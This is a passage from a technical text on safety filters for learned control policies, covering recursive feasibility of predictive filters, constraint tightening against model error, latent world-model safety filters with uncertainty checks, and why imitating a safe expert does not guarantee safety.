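A filter is recursively feasible if having a solution at one step guarantees a solution at every later step. The ten-step check without a terminal condition is not recursively feasible, as the example of the car at 18 m shows. Adding a terminal condition makes it recursively feasible, provided that the terminal controller $\kappa_f$ uses only permitted actions and keeps the machine inside $\mathcal{S}_f$.

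Suppose the filter has a valid plan at step $k$, with actions $u_{0|k}, \dots, u_{N-1|k}$ and a last state $x_{N|k}$ in $\mathcal{S}_f$. The machine takes $u_{0|k}$ and, since the model is correct, arrives exactly at $x_{1|k}$. Now drop the action it has just taken and append one from the terminal controller:

$$\left(u_{1|k},\ u_{2|k},\ \dots,\ u_{N-1|k},\ \kappa_f(x_{N|k})\right)$$

This sequence again has $N$ actions, and it meets every constraint:

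- The states $x_{1|k}, \dots, x_{N|k}$ are allowed because they belonged to the old plan.
- The old actions are permitted for the same reason, and the new one is permitted because $\kappa_f$ uses only permitted actions.
- The new last state, $f(x_{N|k}, \kappa_f(x_{N|k}))$, is in $\mathcal{S}_f$ because $\kappa_f$ keeps the machine there.

The problem therefore has at least one solution at step $k+1$, and the same construction works at every later step. Since each plan's first action leads to an allowed state, the machine never violates a constraint.

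Suppose a car is moving towards the wall at 2 m/s from 65 cm away, and each plan must cover five steps and end at a standstill. One valid plan is to coast for one step, which covers 20 cm, and then brake fully for four, which covers 40 cm and leaves 5 cm. After the first step the car is 45 cm from the wall, and the shifted plan is to brake for four steps and stay stopped for one. This plan is valid whatever the policy proposes next. The optimiser will usually find a plan closer to that proposal, but the constraint can be met without one.

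Wabersich and Zeilinger use a weaker condition on the terminal set. Their terminal controller must keep the machine in allowed states forever, but the machine may leave $\mathcal{S}_f$. The appended state can then lie outside $\mathcal{S}_f$, and the full-length problem may have no solution. In that case, the filter solves the problem for $N-1$ steps, where the rest of the old plan is a solution, then for $N-2$, and so on. If the horizon shrinks to zero, the machine is in $\mathcal{S}_f$ and the terminal controller takes over. The filter goes back to the full horizon as soon as the full-length problem has a solution again.

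### Checking a network's own plan

Solving an optimisation problem at every step is slow, and for nonlinear systems it is hard to guarantee in advance how long the solver will take. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, removed the optimiser from the control loop. They trained a network to copy the whole sequence of actions that an MPC plans, where most earlier work copied only the first. At run time, their algorithm keeps a backup plan in memory and repeats five steps:

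1. The network proposes $N$ actions for the current state.
2. The algorithm simulates them once and checks every constraint, including the terminal condition.
3. If the sequence passes and costs no more than the backup (as measured by the MPC's objective), it becomes the current plan. Otherwise the backup does.
4. The machine takes the first action of the current plan.
5. The algorithm drops that action, appends one from the terminal controller and stores the result as the new backup.

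The machine only follows sequences that have passed the check or are derived from one that did, so its safety does not depend on the network's accuracy. A network with random weights would be just as safe but useless, because the machine would do little except carry out its initial backup. The cost comparison in the third step ensures that the machine eventually reaches its target. It is not needed for safety, and Hose and colleagues note that applying every feasible proposal regardless of cost would also be safe.

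The check is stricter than the optimiser. If the network proposes coasting for five steps from 65 cm, the check fails because the car would hit the wall. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter would let the car coast for one step, since it can replace the other four actions with braking. If the network proposes at 45 cm to coast for one more step and then brake, the car would need 60 cm to stop, so the algorithm falls back on its backup and brakes at the full 5 m/s². With the optimiser, just over 3.6 m/s² would be enough for the first step.

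Hose and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter flying near a wall, with ten state variables and a horizon of one second. Even after training on 9.6 million examples, the network produced a valid sequence for only 72 per cent of new states. Adding the check raised the share of simulated flights that stayed within the constraints from 84.8 per cent to 100 per cent, with the backup replacing the network's plan at about 8 per cent of steps. The simulated quadcopter followed the same equations as the check, so the perfect score confirms the proof but doesn't show how well the method would work on a real aircraft.

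Their other example, a chemical reactor, shows that frequent interventions do not necessarily mean that the network is unsafe. Without the checks, the network was safe in 99.9 per cent of simulations, yet the algorithm used its backup at almost half of all steps, nearly always because the network's plan had a slightly higher cost.

For the quadcopter, the network and the check together took 0.2 milliseconds per step, while the optimiser took more than 1.5 seconds to converge. Hose and colleagues attribute part of the optimiser's time to the terminal constraint and to starting the solver without a good initial guess, so a well-tuned optimiser would narrow the gap.

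An MPC's plans end in the terminal set because the optimiser requires it, and a network that copies them learns to end there too. Human demonstrations are not constrained this way. For example, an action chunk cloned from a motorway driver ends at motorway speed. If the terminal set contains only stationary states, the check would reject every such chunk unless a stopping manoeuvre were first added to the end.

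### What the guarantee depends on

The proof has three premises: the dynamics are known, the terminal set is valid, and a feasible plan exists at the start.

If the dynamics model is wrong, the machine doesn't arrive at the predicted state and the old plan may no longer work. The creeping car's backup plan should stop it 5 cm short of a wall 45 cm away. If its brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 50 cm to stop and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s, even though the plan passed every check. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method guards against such errors by tightening the constraints along the horizon.

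The last step of the proof fails if the terminal set is invalid. Suppose a learned set is slightly too large, containing every state with $d \ge v^2/12$ when the true limit is $d \ge v^2/10$. With a ten-step horizon, the filter finds a plan for a car with $v = 20$ m/s and $d = 36.25$ m, but it can't find one at the next step, even if the car brakes as hard as it can in between.

This premise is the hardest to meet because a computed safe set is usually only approximate. Engineers often soften the terminal condition in response, hoping the optimiser can meet it again later. Lunardi and colleagues note that this ensures neither safety nor recursive feasibility.

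Their alternative makes a weaker assumption, that the machine can safely reach a standstill from every state in the approximate set, even if it has to leave the set to do so. When the optimiser finds no new plan, the machine follows the last valid one to its end. Meanwhile, another processor has $N-1$ steps to compute a safe route from that end to a standstill. Lunardi and colleagues also drop the requirement that every new plan end in the set. Instead, if the last plan had a state in the set $r$ steps ahead, the next plan must have one $r-1$ steps ahead. The constraint moves closer with every step until some later predicted state is in the set, and then it can move to that state. This second scheme is recursively feasible if the machine can always return to the set within $N$ steps of leaving it. On a simulated robot arm, the methods led to fewer constraint violations than standard MPC.

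Even recent work relies partly on sampling here. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026), which extends Hose and colleagues' check, establishes the terminal premise for a linear vehicle model and a robot arm. For a quadcopter and a chain of masses, it tests the premise numerically on dense samples of the terminal set. A sampled set may well be valid, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the sampling.

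The induction requires a feasible plan at the start. A car at 20 m/s and 30 m has no valid plan, and no filter can create one. Hose and colleagues suggest starting from rest, where a plan is easy to construct, or computing one in advance for a known starting state. They also mention running the network unchecked until one of its sequences happens to pass the check, but the guarantee covers only the time after that.

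A lorry that suddenly blocks the road takes away the feasible plan too, because the filter checked the stored one against an empty road.

### Safety for a limited time

Some methods require safety only for a limited time. Ohnishi, Notomista and colleagues (2019), in *Constraint Learning for Control Tasks with Limited Duration Barrier Functions*, call a system safe up to time $T$ if some policy keeps it in the allowed states for all $0 \le t < T$ whenever it starts in a given smaller set. By this definition, the car moving at 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall, is safe up to two seconds, when it hits the wall even under full braking.

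Their limited-duration barrier function $B(x)$ is a danger score, so unlike the margin $h$ it should stay low. The allowed states are those with $B(x) < b$, and the system must start with $B(x) \le b\,e^{-\beta T}$, where $\beta$ is a positive growth rate. From then on, the controller may choose any action that satisfies

$$\dot B \le \alpha\left(b\,e^{-\beta T} - B\right) + \beta B$$

Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which the score changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Once the score exceeds its starting limit, the $\alpha$ term is negative, so the score can grow no faster than $\beta B$. The score therefore takes at least $T$ to grow from $b\,e^{-\beta T}$ to $b$. Like an ordinary barrier condition, this condition applies to one instant at a time, but it limits the score over the whole period.

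A longer guarantee requires a lower starting score. With $\beta = 0.1$ per second, the score must start below 37 per cent of the limit for the guarantee to last ten seconds, and below 14 per cent for it to last twenty.

A limited-duration barrier function is easier to find than an ordinary one, which exists only if some policy can keep the machine safe forever. Ohnishi and colleagues show that the discounted future cost of any policy can serve as a limited-duration barrier function if it is smooth enough. The policy doesn't have to stay safe indefinitely, but the guaranteed duration depends on how long it does.

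A finite guarantee is enough if something renews it before it expires. In a simulation by Ohnishi and colleagues, six robots spread out over an area and had to recharge before their batteries fell below a minimum. A full battery would take 45 time units to reach that minimum at the fastest drain the method allowed for, and the guarantee covered 50. The constraint therefore made each robot return to its charger before its battery ran low, and recharging renewed the guarantee. None of the six ran out. A car heading for a wall has no equivalent of recharging, so a two-second guarantee only delays the crash.

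### Short and long horizons

Engineers still build predictive filters without a terminal condition, although their guarantee is similarly limited. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, tested one on simulated parking. Their policy, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes several manoeuvres at once, and the filter looks for a safe trajectory close to any of the likely ones. They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee recursive feasibility, but the car had no collisions in 100 scenarios with a horizon of either ten or twenty steps.

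Their vehicle model helps explain this. The car travels at no more than 3 m/s, and a speed command takes full effect in the next 0.1-second step, so the car can stop within about 30 cm from any state. A ten-step prediction is therefore always long enough to cover the stopping distance. The result is weak evidence for how well a filter would work on a motorway.

In the same experiments, Jun and Joa compared their filter with a simpler one that follows only the policy's top-ranked manoeuvre. In an open car park, the car using the simpler filter stalled with a ten-step horizon and reached a parking space in none of 50 scenarios. With twenty steps, it reached one in all 50. It had no collisions at either horizon. When a wall blocked the top-ranked manoeuvre, the longer horizon did not help because the filter could not switch to another.

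Longer horizons take more computing time. Lunardi and colleagues describe the time to solve an MPC problem as proportional to the number of steps. Jun and Joa's filter, with twenty steps, took about 80 milliseconds per decision on a fast desktop processor, and it had to make a new decision every 100 milliseconds. Doubling the horizon would probably exceed that limit. Hose and colleagues' check has far more room for longer horizons because it simulates the sequence only once, but it depends on a network that has learned to produce valid long sequences.

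The alternative is to keep the horizon short and use a larger terminal set, but computing that set on a grid requires computation that grows exponentially with the state dimension, and learning it introduces errors. For a machine that can stop quickly, the obvious choice is a modest horizon with standstill as the terminal set, because that set is trivial to verify. A fast car or an aeroplane doesn't have such an easy option.

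A longer horizon also gives model errors more time to grow. If the car's maximum braking deceleration is 1 m/s² lower than in the filter's model, the predicted position is off by 0.5 m after one second of full braking and by 8 m after four seconds.

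## When the predicted rollout is wrong

How fast model error grows along a rollout depends on how far off a single prediction can be and how strongly the dynamics amplify existing errors.

### How a one-step error grows

Let $\hat f$ be a model of the true dynamics $f$ whose prediction for one step is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the model stretches differences by at most a factor $L$, so that two states a distance $\delta$ apart, given the same action, are at most $L\delta$ apart one step later. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Now start the machine and the model in the same state, apply the same actions to both, and let $e_i$ be the distance between the true state $x_i$ and the predicted state $\hat x_i$ after $i$ steps. Then

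$$
\begin{aligned}
e_{i+1} &= \lVert f(x_i,u_i) - \hat f(\hat x_i,u_i) \rVert \\
&\le \lVert f(x_i,u_i) - \hat f(x_i,u_i) \rVert + \lVert \hat f(x_i,u_i) - \hat f(\hat x_i,u_i) \rVert \\
&\le \varepsilon + L\,e_i
\end{aligned}
$$

Each step adds a fresh error of up to $\varepsilon$ and stretches the old one by up to $L$. Since $e_0 = 0$, the error after $N$ steps satisfies

$$e_N \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{N-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^N - 1}{L - 1}$$

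For $L = 1$ the sum is simply $N\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound takes these values:

| $L$ | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

At $L = 0.9$ old errors fade, and the bound does not exceed 0.1 however long the rollout is. At $L = 1.1$ the bound is more than a thousand times the one-step error after 50 steps. In that case, a model with an $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller can be rolled out only about 24 steps further before the bound reaches the same total error.

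The bound is a worst case and is loose for some machines. If an error of one metre counts the same as an error of one metre per second, a car whose brakes are 1 m/s² weaker than modelled has $L \approx 1.05$ and $\varepsilon \approx 0.1$. After ten steps of full braking, the bound is 1.27 and the true error is 1.12. After forty steps, the bound is 12.5 and the true error is 8.9, because the bound grows exponentially while the car's error grows roughly with the square of time.

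### Tightening the constraints

A planner can allow for the error by keeping its predicted states away from the limits. Let $r_i$ be the bound on the prediction error after $i$ steps. If the predicted state at step $i$ is inside the allowed set and at least $r_i$ from its boundary, the true state is allowed too. *Learning Economic Model Predictive Control via Clustering and Kernel-Based Lipschitz Regression* (2025) does this for a learned model, using the same sum of powers of $L$.

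Growing margins also repair the shifted-plan argument, which assumed a perfect model. After one step the machine may be $\varepsilon$ away from where the old plan put it. If it keeps to the remaining actions, the new prediction for $i$ steps later differs from the old one by at most $L^i\varepsilon$. The old plan kept a margin of $r_{i+1}$ at that point, and the new plan needs only $r_i$, which is smaller by exactly $L^i\varepsilon$. The terminal condition needs slack as well. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) surrounds the terminal set with a larger one, from which the terminal controller returns to the terminal set in one step. The required gap between the two sets grows with $L^{N-1}$.

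The margins can eventually take up all the available space. Suppose a robot must stay within 0.5 m of a centre line, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 cm. With $L = 1.1$, the margin is 0.46 m at step 18 and 0.51 m at step 19, so no 19-step plan can pass, even if the robot starts exactly on the line. With $L = 1$, the margin reaches 0.5 m at step 50, and with $L = 0.9$ it stays below 0.1 m. A limit on plan length is a problem for a predictive filter, which needs a horizon long enough to reach its terminal set.

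Alsmeier and colleagues ran into the problem with a simulated drone that moves only up and down. They wanted to replace an MPC with a neural network, and treated the difference between the two controllers' outputs as a disturbance of up to 3 newtons of thrust. With $L = 1.05$ and a horizon of 30 steps, the margin at the last tightened step was 9.41, which removed 31 per cent of the permitted altitude range and 37 per cent of the speed range. By the same formula, no speed would be permitted at a prediction 46 steps ahead. The controller in *Robust contraction-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems* (2025) has no feasible plan with any horizon above ten steps.

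A very accurate model or controller can keep the tightening small for more steps, even when $L$ is large. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026), $L$ is about 1.2, but the permitted error is so small that tightening hardly changed the set of starting states with a feasible plan. By the paper's formula, tightening removes less than 1 per cent of the allowed range at 20 steps, but it would remove all of it at 48.

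Feedback is the more general remedy. The bound assumes that the machine carries out a fixed list of actions, whereas a real controller corrects deviations as they occur. If the planner accounts for that correction, the effective $L$ can fall below 1. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) adds the size of the error, $\sigma$, to the racing car's prediction model as an extra variable. Feedback shrinks $\sigma$ while disturbances enlarge it, and if the shrinking is stronger, $\sigma$ levels off instead of growing with the horizon. Alsmeier and colleagues caution that adding a feedback controller does not by itself guarantee that errors contract, so this still has to be shown.

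All these methods need a value of $\varepsilon$ that holds everywhere the machine might go. Engineers can measure one for a car on a test track, but nobody knows how to obtain one for a robot that predicts what its camera will see when it lifts a bag of sweets.

### Safety filters inside a learned model

A robot of this kind can use a world model. The model's encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and its dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Many world models also have a decoder that turns latent states back into images. Researchers call the rollouts of such a model "imagined". *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines a hallucination as an output that looks plausible but no longer matches reality, and notes that later stages amplify mistakes made by earlier ones.

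Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter that works entirely on latent states. They proceed in four steps:

1. They train a world model on recorded trajectories, which must include failures.
2. People label the recorded images as failed or not, for example according to whether sweets lie on the table. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to be positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones.
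3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces a safety value $V(z)$ and a safety policy that tries to keep this value high. It is the Hamilton-Jacobi value again, with the classifier in place of the distance to the wall.
4. At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state under the task policy's action. If its value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

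The third step uses the update

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(\hat z')\right]\right\}$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted next latent state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1, unrelated to the $\gamma$ of the barrier condition. Because $V$ summarises many imagined steps, any error in those steps ends up in it. To limit the drift in one of their simulations, Nakamura and colleagues started each imagined rollout from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps.

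The filter was first tested on a simulated car with a known safe set. It used images to keep the car safe in 240 of the 250 starting states where safety was possible, compared with 246 for a filter trained on the car's exact state. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe recording, the classifier detected the failure only in the last frame, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value had turned negative 14 steps earlier, as they began to tip. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent over 50 starting positions, and raised safe completions from 64 to 80 per cent.

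Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a poor diffusion policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 successful grasps. With the filter it spilled in four, and in three of those only a single sweet fell. A good policy did equally well with and without the filter.

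The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, but the dynamics network had no basis for predicting how they would move. The limitations they list include the filter's dependence on outcomes the world model can predict, and they claim no formal guarantee. One practical response is to add data from the target setting, as Li (2026) did in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* by fine-tuning a filter on trajectories from the physical humanoid before deployment.

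When the filter hands over to the safety policy, the robot abandons its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted the filter to choose the nearest acceptable action instead, as a barrier function does, but found existing latent safety values poorly suited to this. The classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed" almost at once, so $V$ rates nearly all actions alike until the last moment. $V$ was also inaccurate for the actions the task policy proposes, because reinforcement learning had mostly tried the safety policy's own actions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalised steep changes in the classifier's output and added the task policy's trajectories to the training data.

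In the simulation, the unfiltered policy was safe in 41 per cent of trajectories. Both kinds of filter, trained with the smoother classifier, were safe in all 100. The filter that chose the nearest acceptable action had an average override 45 per cent smaller than the switching filter's. Part of that gap exists because the smoother classifier had made the switching filter's overrides larger. Compared with a switching filter that used the original classifier, which was safe in 97 per cent of trajectories, the reduction is about 27 per cent.

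The hardware result is clearer. In 60 trials with the bag of sweets, the unfiltered policy spilled in 62 per cent and succeeded in 38. The switching filter prevented every spill, but its success rate was still 38 per cent, because the robot stalled instead. The latent barrier function also prevented every spill and succeeded in 80 per cent.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give a simple example of how a hallucination defeats a latent filter. They trained a world model on images of a car that never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict a drive into that area, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. A safety value learned from such rollouts rates the drive as harmless.

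Seo and colleagues check whether the transition, meaning the latent state together with the action, is familiar. Checking only the predicted state would miss the error, because the jump leads to a familiar state. The researchers train several networks, called an ensemble, to make the same prediction from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are missing. The measure of disagreement subtracts the randomness that each network predicts, so a noisy but well-known transition does not count as unfamiliar. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the transition as a failure, just like a toppled block, and the safety value is trained to steer the policy away from whatever leads there.

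They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For example, each of 99 recorded trajectories held out of training gets a score, such as the level of disagreement that 90 per cent of its steps stay below, and the 95th smallest score becomes the threshold. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case at most a tenth of the trajectory's steps set off the alarm.

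This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but it does not bound how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the unfiltered policy failed in 41 per cent of episodes, the original latent filter in 30 per cent and the new one in 20 per cent. The new filter intervened at 38 per cent of steps, compared with 7 per cent for the original, and left 8 per cent of episodes unfinished. A version whose measure of disagreement included ordinary randomness failed in 18 per cent of episodes but left 28 per cent unfinished.

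In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to the failure set itself. A user shows the robot an image of an undesirable outcome, and the filter avoids latent states that are too similar to it. Calibration on labelled pairs of images sets the similarity threshold. In a simulation with a car, they chose the threshold to catch at least 99.5 per cent of truly similar pairs. Yet the learned safety policy kept the car out of the forbidden area from only 92.4 per cent of the starting states where this was possible. The second figure can be lower because the guarantee covers only the similarity measure, while the car's safety also depends on the world model, the safety value and the policy learned from them.

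### Agreement on a wrong answer

Disagreement within an ensemble shows how well the training data determine a prediction, but the networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Researchers have found two ways this happens.

Ensemble disagreement can fail to reveal errors in long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of latent world model on four simulated tasks. Starting from unfamiliar states, they had the model predict 50 steps and replayed the same actions in the simulator. The ensemble's disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further and further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards well-known regions of the latent space, where the networks agree because they have seen plenty of data. They acknowledge that their plots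 of the pull are only qualitative evidence, but they measured the gap between disagreement and error. The predicted rewards were also biased upwards. Models that predict joint positions directly usually become unstable in unfamiliar states, and their disagreement rises along with the error. A disagreement check that works for these models may therefore fail for a latent one.

The predicted rollout can also be wrong because the world changed after training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The images and actions still resembled those in training, so every network in the ensemble predicted the old speed. Cao and Bansal mapped how much the networks disagreed at different positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between the inside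 and outside of the zone. During a test drive, the disagreement stayed below Seo and colleagues' alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

A filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) also failed in the slippery zone. The filter raises its switching threshold when the safety value seems unreliable, which it judges by comparing the value of a state and action with a target computed from the value of the next state. Both come from the same network, trained on the same wrong rollouts, so they can agree even when they are wrong. After the car entered the zone, the comparison showed no discrepancy for several steps, and the car crashed.

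### Measuring the error during operation

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what happens next. Before step $t$, the world model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$. At step $t$, the encoder computes the latent state $z_t$ from the new camera image. The distance between them, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$, is the observed prediction error. In the slippery zone, this error immediately rose sharply because the car had moved further than predicted.

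The filter turns these errors into a radius $q_t$ that should cover most of the next ones. It takes a quantile of the errors so far and adjusts the level $\alpha_t$ of that quantile after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t), \qquad q_{t+1} \approx \text{the } (1-\alpha_{t+1})\text{-quantile of the past errors}$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. With Cao and Bansal's values, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one prediction in five is a miss.

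The filter then searches all latent states within this radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value, and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. The radius is small when the model predicts well, so the filter rarely intervenes. As errors grow, the search covers worse outcomes and the filter intervenes earlier. A fixed maximum radius $q_{\max}$, calibrated on recorded trajectories, keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real. The filter starts with this maximum because it has no prediction errors to use yet.

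In the slippery zone, the growing radius lowered the safety value in time for the safety policy to steer the car around the obstacle. This was a single illustrated drive, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how often it succeeds.

The second test was a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared and a similar success rate. They also created larger errors by changing the time step the model assumed or feeding it delayed images. Their filter kept the highest success rate and failed much less often than the original latent filter and Huriot and colleagues' filter.

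Seo and colleagues' filter had even fewer failures under these changes, but it often stalled. The ensemble that had not responded to the slippery road now triggered the filter so often that the arm could not finish its task. Disagreement was too low on the road and too high here, so moving the threshold is unlikely to be an easy fix. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more episodes unfinished than before, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

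In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw that missed the bin counted as a failure. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded failures and successes with four filters under three conditions, for 480 runs. Under familiar conditions, every filter rescued many throws that would have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter and that of Huriot and colleagues rescued few throws, while the other two still did well. When the world model received images that were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best.

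A replayed recording does not react to the filter, so the hardware test could not show whether the arm would stall as it had in simulation. With the search, each decision took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 decisions per second.

### What the coverage theorem bounds

Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee for the radius $\bar q_t = \min(q_t, q_{\max})$ that the filter uses. Let $m$ be the share of an episode's $T$ steps at which the prediction error exceeds this radius. With a probability of at least $1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}}$,

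$$m \;\le\; \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The theorem therefore bounds how often predictions miss by more than the radius, and contains no statement about collisions.

The first and last terms of the bound come from the adjustment rule. If misses become too frequent, $\alpha_t$ falls until the rule makes the radius infinite and further misses impossible. This works for any sequence of errors, even one chosen by an adversary, but only if the radius has no maximum. Capping the radius at $q_{\max}$ adds the middle term, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$, the share of steps at which the error may exceed the cap. This limit on the share holds with probability $1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}}$, provided the new episode comes from the same source as the calibration data.

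With the settings of the simulated arm ($\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$, $\alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.05$), the bound is $0.3 + 17/T$. In an episode of 100 steps, the error exceeds the radius at no more than 47 per cent of steps, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For episodes of 24 steps or fewer, the bound is above 100 per cent and so gives no guarantee. The hardware settings give a weaker guarantee. Over ten seconds of operation, the error exceeds the radius at no more than 56 per cent of steps, and the probability of this is only guaranteed to be at least 75 per cent.

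Even a much tighter bound would not limit the collision rate, because the misses it permits could all fall in the half-second before a crash. The safety value could also be wrong for a latent state that the model predicted correctly, or the safety policy could fail to prevent an avoidable collision. The filter's interventions also produce recoveries that the calibration trajectories may not contain, which undermines the assumption about the source of the data. Cao and Bansal mention this last problem and describe their method as reactive, with no formal safety guarantee.

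The braking car can crash even if no prediction error ever exceeds the radius. Suppose it approaches the wall at 20 m/s from 60 m away, on a wet road where the brakes deliver 4 m/s² but the model assumes 5. The observed prediction error is zero while the car coasts. Once it brakes, each one-step prediction is off by about 0.1, so a radius of 0.11 covers every error. Searching within that radius lowers the calculated margin by less than half a metre, but the true margin at this speed is 10 m smaller than the calculated one because the error accumulates over the stop. A filter that switches to full braking when the calculated margin runs out lets the car coast until it is 42 m from the wall. The car needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 8 m/s.

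## Why copying a safe expert does not guarantee a safe policy

An expert has driven for months without breaking a constraint, and a policy trained on the recordings reproduces the expert's actions almost exactly. It is tempting to conclude that the policy is safe:

1. The expert never violates the constraint.
2. At the states in the recordings, the policy's actions are close to the expert's.
3. Therefore the policy never violates the constraint.

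The conclusion does not follow, because it concerns the states the policy reaches, while premise 2 covers only those the expert reached. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) aims for a small "imitation gap", defined as the largest distance between the policy's state and the expert's during a rollout from the same start, averaged over starting states. Behaviour cloning instead minimises the difference between their actions along the expert's path. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) bounds the imitation gap by the error on the expert's path multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Like the formula for model error, this is an upper bound, so it does not show whether a better learning algorithm could avoid the growth.

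### Exponential growth in a stable system

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, for some systems, no algorithm that returns an ordinary kind of policy can avoid compounding error. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. It does not know the dynamics, and it cannot try out actions or ask the expert for more information.

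The systems look harmless because if two copies of one start in slightly different states and receive the same actions, the difference between them fades exponentially. The difference also fades when the expert is in control. The expert is deterministic, and its action is a smooth function of the current state. Simchowitz and colleagues call a learned policy "simple" if its average action is also a smooth function of the current state alone and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary smooth network trained on squared error fits this description.

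Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error, up to a constant, that a learner can achieve on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations. For every algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a system on which the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least

$$C \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steeply the policy's action changes with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply it curves. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for a task of 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps. The expert's cost is zero in every run, and the policy's large costs occur in a fixed share of runs, so they are not just rare accidents.

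The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Both have two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. In the demonstrations that matter, $p$ is always zero, and the two systems and their experts behave identically. They differ only in what happens once $p$ is not zero. Suppose a policy copies the expert's response to $q$ and responds to $p$ by adding $a\,p$. With one permitted choice of the constants, $p$ then evolves as

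$$p_{k+1} = (1.4 + a)\,p_k \quad\text{or}\quad p_{k+1} = (-0.9 + a)\,p_k$$

depending on the system. The expert in system 1 uses $a = -1.4$ and the expert in system 2 uses $a = 0.9$, and each removes an error in a single step. In the wrong system, either response makes the error 2.3 times as large at every step. The best compromise is $a = -0.25$, which still makes the error grow by 15 per cent per step in both. An error of 1 mm exceeds 10 cm after 33 steps.

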